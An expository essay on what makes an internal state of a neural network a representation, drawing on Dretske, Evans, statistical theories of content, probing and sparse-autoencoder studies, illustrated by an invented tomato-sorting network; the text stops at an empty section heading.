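# When an Internal State Is a Representation: Information, Malfunction and Content in Learned Systems

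## The question and a simple system to test it on

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state or part of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, finds the idea in Aristotle, who compared the senses to wax that takes on the imprint of a signet ring but none of its gold. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain how a person, an animal or a machine manages some task. A state inside the system keeps track of something outside, and the system uses that state as a stand-in when it acts. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also use the word when they write that a network represents edges, dogs or the mood of a sentence. Whether such a claim is true depends on what makes a state a representation, which is an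 old philosophical question. The answer affects what an experiment on a network can establish.

The colours in a photograph of a red wall result from the light that came off the wall, so anyone who looks at the print can learn something about the wall. The rings in a tree stump similarly let an onlooker learn how long the tree lived, but, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads them. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, and at a certain point it closes a switch that turns on the heating. The bend results from the temperature, much as the rings result from the years, but another part of the thermostat depends on the bend. An image classifier, a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each category on a list, contains many states that depend on the picture and affect later states. Which of them stand for something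 in the picture, and which merely result from it?

### Content, vehicle and error

A *representation* is an internal state or output that has content and can therefore be correct or incorrect. Its *content* is what it represents as being the case, which determines when it is correct. For example, a map with the content that the river runs north of the town is correct if the river is there. The *vehicle* is the physical state or pattern of activity that carries the content, such as the lines of ink on the map. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state has incorrect content.

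People who study networks often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two well-known papers in which a feature is sometimes a detector inside the network and sometimes a dog's head in the picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend keeping the two apart because they belong to different research questions. Someone could correctly determine whether the vehicle is one unit or a pattern across many units and still be wrong about the content, such as whether a classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

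The hard part of the definition is correctness. If a state's content were whatever caused it, the state could never be wrong. Martínez offers this as a toy theory that no one has ever endorsed. A red wall in normal light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb can produce the same print. On the toy theory, the print's content is that the wall is either red, or white and lit by a red bulb, so the print is correct in both cases. Philosophers call this the problem of error, or the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content. It threatens any theory that explains content by causes or correlations alone. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask why, if a horse in poor light sets off the brain state that dogs usually set off, that state is a mistaken "dog" and not a correct report of something broader.

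Martínez separates two questions. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all, and the content question is what content a given representation has. Many theorists agree that river pebbles are not representations and that some activity in the visual part of the brain probably is. They disagree about many cases in between, including chemical signalling among bacteria and the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Trained networks are also among the disputed cases.

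### How a neural network works

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function built out of simple parts called units, which stand in layers. The input layer holds the data, for example the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's *activation* for that input. For unit *j* the activation is

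*a<sub>j</sub>* = *f*(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>ji</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*),

where the *a<sub>i</sub>* are the activations in the layer below, the *w<sub>ji</sub>* are the weights on the connections and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the bias. A common choice for *f* is max(0, *z*), which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Units that belong neither to the input nor to the output are hidden units. At the output end, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) show a network that scores a picture of a Samoyed, a white dog, at 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "Papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

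A training procedure sets the weights. Engineers start with random weights, run labelled examples through the network and compute a *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) uses half the sum of the squared differences. For each weight, the procedure calculates whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the engineers measure performance on a test set of examples they kept out of training.

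One of the networks in the 1986 paper had to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so adding up the inputs directly cannot solve the task. Training produced a solution with two hidden units. Each unit's weights on one side of the middle are equal in size and opposite in sign to the matching weights on the other side. In a symmetrical row the contributions cancel, a negative bias keeps both hidden units off, and the output unit comes on. In any other row one of the two hidden units comes on and suppresses the output.

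Such cases do not support the conclusion that Rumelhart and colleagues drew from them. The training procedure has to decide when each hidden unit should be active, and they wrote that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". But when a unit is active depends on which inputs switch it on, and the example of the photograph of the wall showed that a list of causes does not determine what a state represents.

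### The loose sense and the strict one

Machine learning mostly uses "representation" in a sense where the difference does not arise. LeCun and colleagues describe every layer of a deep network as a level of representation, typically with edges in the first layer, small arrangements of edges in the second and parts of familiar objects in later layers. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) puts the activations of all hidden units into one long vector and calls it the network's internal representation of the input. In this sense, a vector is a representation if the network computes it from the input on the way to the output, regardless of whether or how the rest of the network uses any particular number in it.

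Engineers have good reason to talk this way, since they need a word for the intermediate encodings that they compare, compress and reuse. Landau and Keren grant that this engineering sense serves them well without any account of what fixes content. Philosophers of cognitive science use a stricter sense, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour, as Williams and colleagues put it. They add that machine learning researchers presumably chose the word because they assumed that activations do have such a function, which would mean that the engineering sense gets its appeal from the stricter one.

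A problem arises when evidence for a loose claim is used to support a strict one. Landau and Keren's example is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues (2024) reported that similarities between inputs are represented more alike across models as the models get larger and better. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. But the measurements compare patterns of similarity among activations, which doesn't explain why a given activation should have one content and not another. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who argue that larger models leave more room for chance agreement. When they corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, though more local convergence remained.

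### Information, usable information, used information

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation" into three levels, a finer division than loose and strict. Researchers from all three fields wrote the paper together.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The state must depend statistically on the thing, and the dependence must not be spurious. This is so permissive that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. It also means that causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes, which conflicts with a condition that Martínez lists as widely agreed, that A can represent B without B representing A.

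Level 1 also leaves no room for error, as Baker and colleagues show with prism glasses. One person looks at the world normally, and another wears glasses that swap left and right. At least at first, the wearer reaches left for objects that are on the right, and the natural explanation is that the wearer's visual state misrepresents where things are. Yet the two people's visual states carry the same amount of information about the scene, because swapping left and right loses nothing. Anyone who knew about the glasses could work out an object's true position from the wearer's visual state just as well as from the other person's. So a shortage of information cannot be what makes a state erroneous.

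Level 2 requires information that the system could use. The information must be relevant to the system's goals, be in a format that later stages could read, or both. For a rat in a maze, the route to the food is useful and the texture of the walls normally is not. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. A common test of format is whether a linear decoder, which only computes weighted sums, can recover the property from the state. Assumptions about the task make error possible again. Some electrical outlets look like faces, and a brain area that responded the same way to both would, at Level 1, correctly represent "face or outlet". If the area's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. However, Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 provides no way to settle a disagreement about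 what the task is.

At Level 3, the state must causally affect what the system does. When someone judges the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots, many of their neural states may carry information about the directions of individual dots, but only the states that contribute to the judgement count. Researchers usually establish this by changing the state and seeing whether behaviour changes with it. With the prism glasses, the fault at Level 3 is in the step from seeing to reaching. Information about the object's position is still available, but the wearer uses it wrongly when reaching.

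Baker and colleagues want researchers to be clear about which level a claim belongs to. They do not treat the levels as a ranking, since a study of what a layer makes available does not need Level 3. In an informal poll at their conference poster in 2024, some visitors said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and none reported the reverse.

None of the levels implies a mind. People with blindsight respond to things they do not consciously see, so a visual representation can shape behaviour without being conscious. Baker and colleagues also think it plausible that a system could have representations at all three levels and still lack beliefs or genuine understanding, and they mention that many researchers take this view of language models. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes having a representation and reasoning well with it from being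 able to acquire another, which is a more modest capacity than belief or understanding. Two programs could have the same correct map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, and so give the same answer to every question about that map. If both then received a report on each of the fifteen possible connections in a new environment, perhaps only one could turn the reports into a new map.

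### A tomato sorter

The accounts of representation are easier to compare on one small example. The example and its numbers are invented. Engineers trained a network to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, using pictures from a camera above a conveyor belt. In the training set, every ripe tomato was red and no unripe one was. A unit that responded to redness would therefore have produced exactly the same loss as one that responded to ripeness, so training could not favour either. The finished network has a hidden unit, *h*, which fires when its activation is above zero. The network outputs "ripe" when *h* fires and "unripe" otherwise.

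The engineers then ran 1,000 new tomatoes through the sorter, including some that turn red before they are ripe and some that stay green when ripe.

| Tomatoes | Number | *h* fires | *h* does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe and red | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Ripe and green-skinned | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Unripe and red | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Unripe and green-skinned | 460 | 10 | 450 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

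The sorter labels 900 tomatoes correctly and 100 incorrectly. It labels 50 ripe tomatoes "unripe" and 50 unripe tomatoes "ripe". Of those 50 unripe tomatoes, 40 are red and 10 are green.

A second hidden unit, *g*, has the same activation as *h* for every tomato, but *g* has no outgoing connections. A researcher who recorded only activations could not tell the two units apart. At Levels 1 and 2, *g* is as good a candidate for a representation as *h*, but at Level 3 only *h* is a candidate, because the sorter would work just as well without *g*.

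To judge whether *h* represents something, and what, one has to settle six things, in this order:

1. Is there an information link? That is, does the firing of *h* tell an observer anything about the tomato under the camera?
2. What is the content of the output "ripe", and which tomato is it of? Gareth Evans asked much the same about photographs.
3. What standard makes an output faulty? The engineers wanted ripe tomatoes, but the training set rewarded red ones equally well.
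4. What kind of fault is it? "Ripe" for a red unripe tomato, "ripe" after interference has scrambled the picture, and "ripe" with nothing on the belt may call for different descriptions.
5. Does the network use the state, as it uses *h* and does not use *g*?
6. Which of the candidate contents does the state have? For *h* the obvious candidates are "ripe" and "red", and the 40 red unripe tomatoes are errors on the first and correct on the second.

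## Testing whether a state carries information

The strictest test for an information link comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, later summarised. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

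where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The signal has to make it certain that *s* is *F*, and it must not have been certain before. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that there is some is 1. The role of *k* is easiest to see in chess. A player who learns that her opponent's knight is not on one square also gets the information that it is on another, if she already knows that the opponent's own pieces fill every other square it could have reached. An onlooker who doesn't know this learns only where the knight is not.

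The probabilities must also result from a lawful dependence. Two rooms may both be at 72°F, but the thermometer in one carries no information about the temperature in the other, because it would have read 72 however warm or cold the other room was.

In the tomato sorter, *h* fired for 500 tomatoes, and 450 of them were ripe. If we treat the counts as probabilities, the firing of *h* raises the probability of "ripe" from 0.5 to 0.9. That is a large rise, but 0.9 is less than 1, so *h* does not carry the information that the tomato is ripe. Nor does it carry the information that the tomato is red, because only 490 of the 500 were red (0.98). *h* does carry some odder information. When it stays off, the tomato is certain to be green-skinned (500 out of 500, against 510 out of 1,000 overall). When it fires, the tomato is certain to be "red or unripe", which was already true of 950 of the 1,000.

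### Why certainty, and what it costs

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but not together. It might give a 0.91 probability that a tomato is ripe and a 0.91 probability that it is undamaged, but a probability below 0.9 that it is both. Second, information could be lost along a chain even though every link passed it on. If C makes B 0.91 probable, and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. This would violate what Dretske called the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy should lose nothing. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say they have the information that it is.

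Dretske argued that every measurement takes some conditions as fixed, such as a sound spring in a voltmeter, and that we should calculate the probabilities assuming those conditions hold. This was his reply to the objection that nothing in nature is certain, since the spring could weaken. He conceded that what may count as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter. His reply doesn't help *h*, because 90 of the 1,000 tomatoes had a colour that did not match their ripeness, which is too many to set aside as departures from fixed conditions.

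The more serious problem is that a signal can never carry false information. If the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given the signal, then *s* is *F*. Dretske welcomed this, and compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. But a representation must be capable of being wrong, so its content cannot simply be the information it carries at the time.

### The learning period

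Dretske explained how a state can have false content by proposing that information fixes the content of a type of state during learning, and that later instances of that type keep the content whether or not they carry the information. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at that place because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information, but a careless map-maker can still put blue where there is no water. Similarly, adults show a child birds and other things, and correct the child's answers, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and calls it a bird, the same type of structure has occurred again, but its content is false.

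The proposal also needs to explain why the child learns one thing and not another that always goes with it. For example, every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, yet the child learns "water" rather than "contains oxygen". Dretske answered that this depends on which properties of the signal cause the child's response, and that new samples can show which ones do. A child who had become sensitive to oxygen would also say "water" to rust. The 90 mismatched tomatoes provide the same kind of test for *h*.

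The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised two objections in 1984, both covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. The first is that learning has no principled end, since children go on using words rightly and wrongly for years. The second would hold even if learning ended on a known day. Suppose a pupil finishes learning "dog" and straight afterwards mistakes a fox for a dog. If the fox had turned up just before the lessons ended, it would have set off the same state. We could then conclude that the pupil learned "dog or fox" and is now correct. It doesn't help to answer that the teacher meant "dog", because then the teacher's thoughts supply the content, and the theory was supposed to explain how thoughts get their content.

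Trained networks escape part of the first objection, because engineers know exactly when they stopped changing the weights. But as Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, language models go through pre-training and then tuning with a different objective, so someone would have to choose which stage fixes the content. Fodor's other objection applies in full. A red unripe tomato on the last day of training would presumably have set off *h* just as one did later. If the engineers had labelled it "unripe", the loss would have risen and the weights would have shifted, which is a reason to call the response an error. But this makes the label the standard for error, and the label came from people who had ripeness in mind.

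Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, add that the original difficulties seem to return within the learning period. Learners make mistakes during this period, and the probabilities are no closer to 1 than they are afterwards. Dretske came to rely more on a state's function, meaning what it is supposed to indicate.

### Measuring the link in bits

If certainty is too much to ask, the natural alternative is a matter of degree. The mathematical theory of communication supplies a measure. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a property *Z* is

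*H*(*Z*) = −Σ P(*z*) log<sub>2</sub> P(*z*),

summed over the values the property can take. A fair die has log<sub>2</sub> 6, or about 2.6 bits of uncertainty, and a fair coin has 1 bit. The *mutual information* between *Z* and a state is the average amount by which learning the state reduces that uncertainty:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

Half of the 1,000 tomatoes are ripe, so the uncertainty about ripeness is 1 bit before *h* is observed. If *h* fires, the tomato is ripe with probability 0.9, which leaves −0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If *h* does not fire, the probability is 0.1, which also leaves 0.47 bits, so *h* carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about ripeness.

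Of the 1,000 tomatoes, 490 are red, so the uncertainty about redness starts at 0.9997 bits. When *h* fires, the probability of red is 0.98, which leaves 0.14 bits. When *h* does not fire, no tomato is red, which leaves 0 bits. Each case covers half the tomatoes, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.07 bits, and *h* carries roughly 0.93 bits of information about redness.

Now suppose a fault leaves *h* stuck on, so that it fires for all 1,000 tomatoes. The probability that a tomato is ripe given that *h* fires is then 0.5, the same as the proportion of ripe tomatoes overall. So *h* carries 0 bits about ripeness, or about anything else that varies from one tomato to the next, even though it still fires for every ripe tomato.

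| Property | Bits of uncertainty before | Bits left, given *h* | Bits carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripeness | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Redness | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Ripeness, with *h* stuck on | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

These figures depend on both the unit and this batch of tomatoes. On a farm whose tomatoes mostly stayed green when ripe, the same unit with the same weights would carry a different amount of information about ripeness. The figures also measure how much information the unit carries, not what its content is. Dretske made this complaint about communication theory in general. He pointed out that one can average the amounts of information in two messages, but one can't average the news that his grandmother had a stroke with the news that his daughter is getting married. Reversing the unit's responses would not change the figures either. A unit that fired for exactly the tomatoes that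 leave *h* off would carry the same 0.53 bits about ripeness, much as the prism glasses swapped left and right without losing information.

### Statistical theories of content

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have nevertheless tried to get content out of statistical dependence. Artiga and Sebastián discuss theories by Robert Rupert (from 1999), Chris Eliasmith (from 2000) and Marius Usher (from 2001). These theories compare probabilities and do not require any of them to be 1. On Usher's version, a state *R<sub>i</sub>* represents *S<sub>i</sub>* if

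P(*R<sub>i</sub>* | *S<sub>i</sub>*) > P(*R<sub>i</sub>* | *S<sub>j</sub>*) for every other thing *S<sub>j</sub>*, and

P(*S<sub>i</sub>* | *R<sub>i</sub>*) > P(*S<sub>i</sub>* | *R<sub>j</sub>*) for every other state *R<sub>j</sub>*.

Suppose that dogs, wolves and fat cats all sometimes set off a brain state. On one theory, the state represents dogs if dogs set it off more reliably than wolves or cats do, and if it is better evidence of a dog than any other state is. A state that responds to all mammals fails the second condition. Eliasmith also requires a causal link and the highest statistical dependence in both directions, while Rupert uses only the first condition and limits it to natural kinds. All three theories allow for mistakes, since a wolf can set off the "dog" state without becoming part of what it represents. The theories also resemble how neuroscientists look for the stimulus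 that makes a cell respond most.

Artiga and Sebastián argue that the room for mistakes is too small. Drone flies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose each insect sets off a predator's "bee" state in 60% of encounters, and 60% of the insects are flies. Then 60% of the state's activations are false alarms. Bees also set off the state no more reliably than flies do, so it does not represent bees under Usher's first condition. But it is hard to explain why the predator passes up a harmless meal unless the state represents a bee, or at least something dangerous.

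A defender could reply that the state represents bee-looking things, but this invites the second objection, that a state usually depends more strongly on its near causes than on its far ones. An area of the human brain that seems to respond to faces will depend more closely on earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, than on the faces themselves. In the sorter, *h* switches on for a certain set of pixel patterns and no others, so it carries a full 1 bit about whether the picture belongs to that set, compared with 0.93 about redness and 0.53 about ripeness. A theory that picks the strongest dependence would therefore imply that *h* represents a class of pixel patterns. Eliasmith proposed to exclude causes that a description of the system's own computations already covers. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this would exclude too much, since some brain states do represent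 other brain states, and too little, since light and the look of a face lie outside the computation.

The strict inequalities also prevent two states from representing the same thing. If sight and hearing both track the path of a moving object, only the state that is better evidence of the path can represent it. In the sorter, *g* copies *h* exactly, so neither is better evidence than the other and neither would represent anything. Rupert allowed roughly tied causes to share a state's content, and a similar allowance would let *h* and *g* have the same content. But then the predator's alarm would count as an ambiguous state that correctly represents "bee or fly", and its errors would again not count as errors.

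The last objection seems to me the most damaging. These theories give a way to find a state's content only once we assume that the state is a representation. Information can't identify which states are representations, because almost everything carries information about its causes. Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding some notion of function. Despite their objections, mutual information is still a good way to test whether a state is linked to something, though a bad way to determine what the state represents.

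### Probing a trained network

In a real network the link is rarely visible in a single unit, so researchers look for it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. In an example Harding invented, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if the model's activations carry information about parts of speech, which a probe can test.

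1. Choose a property, such as part of speech, and the layer to examine.
2. Label a set of inputs for that property. The set should include cases where the property comes apart from others that usually accompany it, like the tomatoes whose colour does not match their ripeness.
3. Run the inputs through the network without changing its weights, and record the activations.
4. Train the probe on some of the recorded activations and their labels. The usual first choice is a linear decoder.
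5. Measure the probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen, and compare it with the controls.

A probe that read only *h* would learn to answer "ripe" when it fires, and would be correct for 900 of the 1,000 tomatoes. A second probe, trained to predict redness, would be correct for 990. A probe's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the information in the activations. If a property has two equally common values and the probe's error rate is *e*, the activations carry at least 1 − *H*(*e*) bits about it, where *H*(*e*) is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. For *e* = 0.1, this again gives 0.53 bits. Accuracy doesn't give an upper bound, because a probe that fails may be too weak to read information that is there.

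A positive result therefore shows that the activations carry information about the property, for inputs like those tested, in a form that this kind of probe can read. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, because a probe would do equally well on the disconnected unit *g*. It also doesn't show whether the state represents the labelled property or something correlated with it, since both probes on *h* succeed.

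Even the modest conclusion needs controls. The simplest is to compare the probe's score with the score from always giving the most common label. If 95% of the tomatoes were ripe, a probe could score 95% without using the activations. Another control is to shuffle the labels at random and train the same probe again. It should then do no better than chance on unseen tomatoes. If it does better, the training and test sets probably overlap, perhaps because each contains a photograph of the same tomato. The probe's accuracy on the shuffled training examples shows how much it can memorise. Language needs a stricter control because the same words appear in both sets. The researcher can give each word a random label and keep that label wherever the word occurs. A probe that predicts these labels well has memorised which label goes with each word, and it may have done the same with parts of speech.

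A probe can also be so powerful that its success reveals little about the network. The network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot carry more information about a property than the input did. A large image classifier trained on the raw pixels could detect ripeness quite accurately, but this would reveal nothing about the sorter. If the same classifier were attached to a hidden layer that preserves most of the picture, its accuracy would again be due mainly to the classifier. It is therefore best to begin with a simple probe and report how much accuracy depends on the probe's size.

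### Networks that have learned nothing

The remaining control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. A hidden unit with random weights still adds up pixel values, and red tomatoes give different sums from green ones, so the unit may well carry some information about redness before training. We can credit learning only with the difference between the trained and untrained networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to a popular way of finding readable features in language models. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild such a vector *x* from a small number of active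 units, called latents:

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

Training rewards a close match between *x̂* and *x* while keeping most entries of *z* at zero. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder needs no labels. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a latent most and describe what those texts have in common.

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before its first training step. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input. They also built a control for which no description should work, by giving the trained model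 a new random vector each time a token occurred.

For each model and layer they studied, they trained an autoencoder on 100 million tokens, with 32 latents active at a time, and sampled 100 of its latents. A large language model wrote a description of each latent from example texts. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

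In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. But in the smallest models the random versions scored lower, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess found clear gaps between trained and random networks. The main experiments cover only one family of models and one describing model, and the repeated runs with different random seeds cover only the smallest Pythia.

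The trained and untrained models differed more in what their latents responded to than in their scores. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent in a middle layer responded to "trainers", and another to "Fest" in names like "Comic Fest". A latent in the trained model responded to talk of economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference by the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low when a single token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random models and did not show the same rise. Some latents in the trained model had activations spread over many tokens and still fitted their descriptions well, which is better evidence of learning than a high average score.

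It makes sense that random networks do this well, because a word still gets the same vector every time it enters, and random weights tend to keep different vectors apart. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. If an input *x* combines a few features *z* out of many, so that *x* = *Dz* plus some noise, then multiplying by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = *WDz* plus altered noise, which still combines the same few features. Their small experiments suggest that random networks may even make this structure more pronounced, but they leave open which effect explains the results. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, but their study undermines the inference that if a feature is easy to describe, the network must have learned it.

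Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the autoencoder partly random instead and left the language model trained. Autoencoders with partly random components came close to fully trained ones on how well descriptions fitted the latents (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single latents predicted chosen concepts (0.69 against 0.72, with chance at 0.50). They attribute part of the second result to the number of latents, since some will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from. If latents fired at random on half of inputs, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the labels on ten examples, so about 72 of the 73,728 latents in one of their autoencoders would match all ten. Testing on fresh examples would expose these chance matches. But a random direction can also correlate with a concept on fresh examples,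 because the trained model's activations already carry information about the concept.

However, the near-tie on descriptions comes from a lenient baseline. Its latents started in random directions, but training could turn each by up to about 37 degrees and freely adjust when it fired. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed at random the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built vectors from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, the kind that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%.

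## Stating what an output says and which object it is of

Probes and autoencoders measure what an observer can learn from a network's activations over many inputs. But the sorter's output "ripe" concerns one tomato, and to judge it we need to know what property it ascribes and which tomato it is of. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), gave a way to answer both questions, using photographs as his example. Evans died in 1980 before finishing the book, and John McDowell edited it. The chapter on information comes from drafts Evans never finalized, which may be why it leaves some important terms undefined.

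### Content without names

Suppose a photograph shows a red ball on top of a yellow square. Evans wrote its content as

Red(*x*) & Ball(*x*) & Yellow(*y*) & Square(*y*) & On Top Of(*x*, *y*).

This is an *open sentence*, which has variables in place of names. It has one variable for each object in the picture, but it doesn't specify which ball or which square. It is neither true nor false on its own, though it is true of some pairs of objects and false of others. The properties and relations in it make up the photograph's *predicative content*.

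Yet a photograph is always of some particular ball. Evans explained this by how the photograph came about:

1. Find a mechanism that takes in objects and produces outputs with contents of this kind, as a camera does.
2. Check that the mechanism is reliable, so that whether a property appears in the output depends on the state of the object. An occasional malfunction doesn't matter.
3. Write the predicative content of the output as an open sentence.
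4. Find the objects that were the input when the mechanism produced this output. The output is *of* those objects.
5. Compare the content with those objects to judge how accurately the mechanism worked on that occasion.

We learn which ball was photographed from the photograph's history, not its content. If bad film made the ball look orange, the photograph would still be of that red ball, so we could call it inaccurate.

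The tomato sorter has the same structure. If we take the engineers' label at face value, the output "ripe" has the content Ripe(*x*) and is of the tomato that was under the camera. These steps settle the form of the content and what to compare it with, but not which property belongs in it, so they give no reason to choose Ripe(*x*) over Red(*x*).

### Two tomatoes that look the same

Suppose tomato A passes under the camera, followed by tomato B, which looks exactly like it. The camera produces the same pixel values for both, so the network has the same activations and outputs "ripe" both times. The two outputs have the same predicative content, but one is of A and the other is of B. If A is ripe and B is one of the red unripe tomatoes, only the first output is correct.

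Even with a perfect probe, a researcher could not tell which of the two tomatoes an output is of, because the activations don't differ. The researcher has to look outside the network, for example at a log of what was on the belt.

A description, by contrast, picks out whatever fits it. "The heaviest tomato in the crate" picks out the heaviest one even if nobody has ever seen it. Evans invented a name that works this way when he stipulated that "Julius" refers to whoever invented the zip. Chrisley, in *Singular Terms and Reference*, places such names between descriptions and ordinary proper names. If historians had credited the wrong inventor, "Julius" would still have referred to the real one, because only the real one fits. Suppose that the only ripe tomato in the building is in a storeroom when B goes under the camera. The storeroom tomato fits Ripe(*x*) and B does not, but the output "ripe"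 is still of B.

In conversation, the object that fits a description can also differ from the object that prompted it. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, recalls an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. Someone at a party sees a woman drinking water from a martini glass and remarks on "the man drinking a martini". The speaker means the woman, even if a man out of sight fits the description.

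### Is the account consistent?

The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 2010 that Evans made incompatible claims about what an output says and which object it is of. The content of an output is either an open sentence or an existential one, such as "there is a red ball on top of a yellow square", and neither contains anything that stands for a particular ball. But on Burge's reading, an output is of a particular ball only if we must evaluate its content by asking whether that ball satisfies it. Burge argued that if the content doesn't single out a ball, it isn't of one.

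Grush replies that Burge misread the definition, which mentions the accuracy of the mechanism, not of the content. To show the difference, he imagines watching Fat Tony hand some loot to Two-Gun Rathbone and writing a statement with the names removed, "X handed the loot to Y". The statement is equally true of another handover, from Corky Sivella to Bootsie Tomasulo. But to find out whether Grush is a good witness, we have to compare his statement with the handover he watched, not with the other one.

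The reply does remove the contradiction. Suppose an output has the content φ(*x*) and its source object is *s*. Then

the mechanism worked accurately on that occasion if and only if φ(*s*).

The content φ(*x*) contains no name, and *s* comes from the history of the output. We can still check the content against *s*, just as we can check the condition "*x* is greater than 5" against 7 even though the condition doesn't mention 7.

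However, I think Grush exaggerates when he calls the two kinds of accuracy entirely different. We judge the witness by whether his statement is true of the people he saw, so we do evaluate the content against particular people. Burge's gloss was therefore more accurate than Grush allows, but Burge wrongly assumed that the content itself must determine which particulars it is evaluated against. He may still be right that perception has content that singles out individual objects. That would make Evans wrong about perception, but not inconsistent.

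Content was supposed to determine when a representation is correct, but on this account the outputs of A and B have the same content and only one of them is correct. Correctness for such outputs therefore depends on the source object as well as the predicative content. The existential version, "there is a ripe tomato", would avoid this problem because its truth doesn't depend on the output's history. But it would be true whenever the batch contained a ripe tomato. Since the batch contained both ripe and unripe tomatoes, all 50 wrong "ripe" outputs and all 50 wrong "unripe" outputs would count as correct. The open sentence is therefore the better way to write the content of the sorter's outputs.

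The witness example also hides a difficulty about what counts as the input. The lamp above the belt, the light from the tomato and the pattern of pixels all help cause the output "ripe". We choose the tomato because lamps and pixels can't be ripe. But if the content were that the pixels form a certain pattern, we would have to compare the output with the picture instead. We can't identify the source object without some idea of the content. With the witness, we already have that idea because we know what witnesses are for.

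### Being of an object and thinking about it

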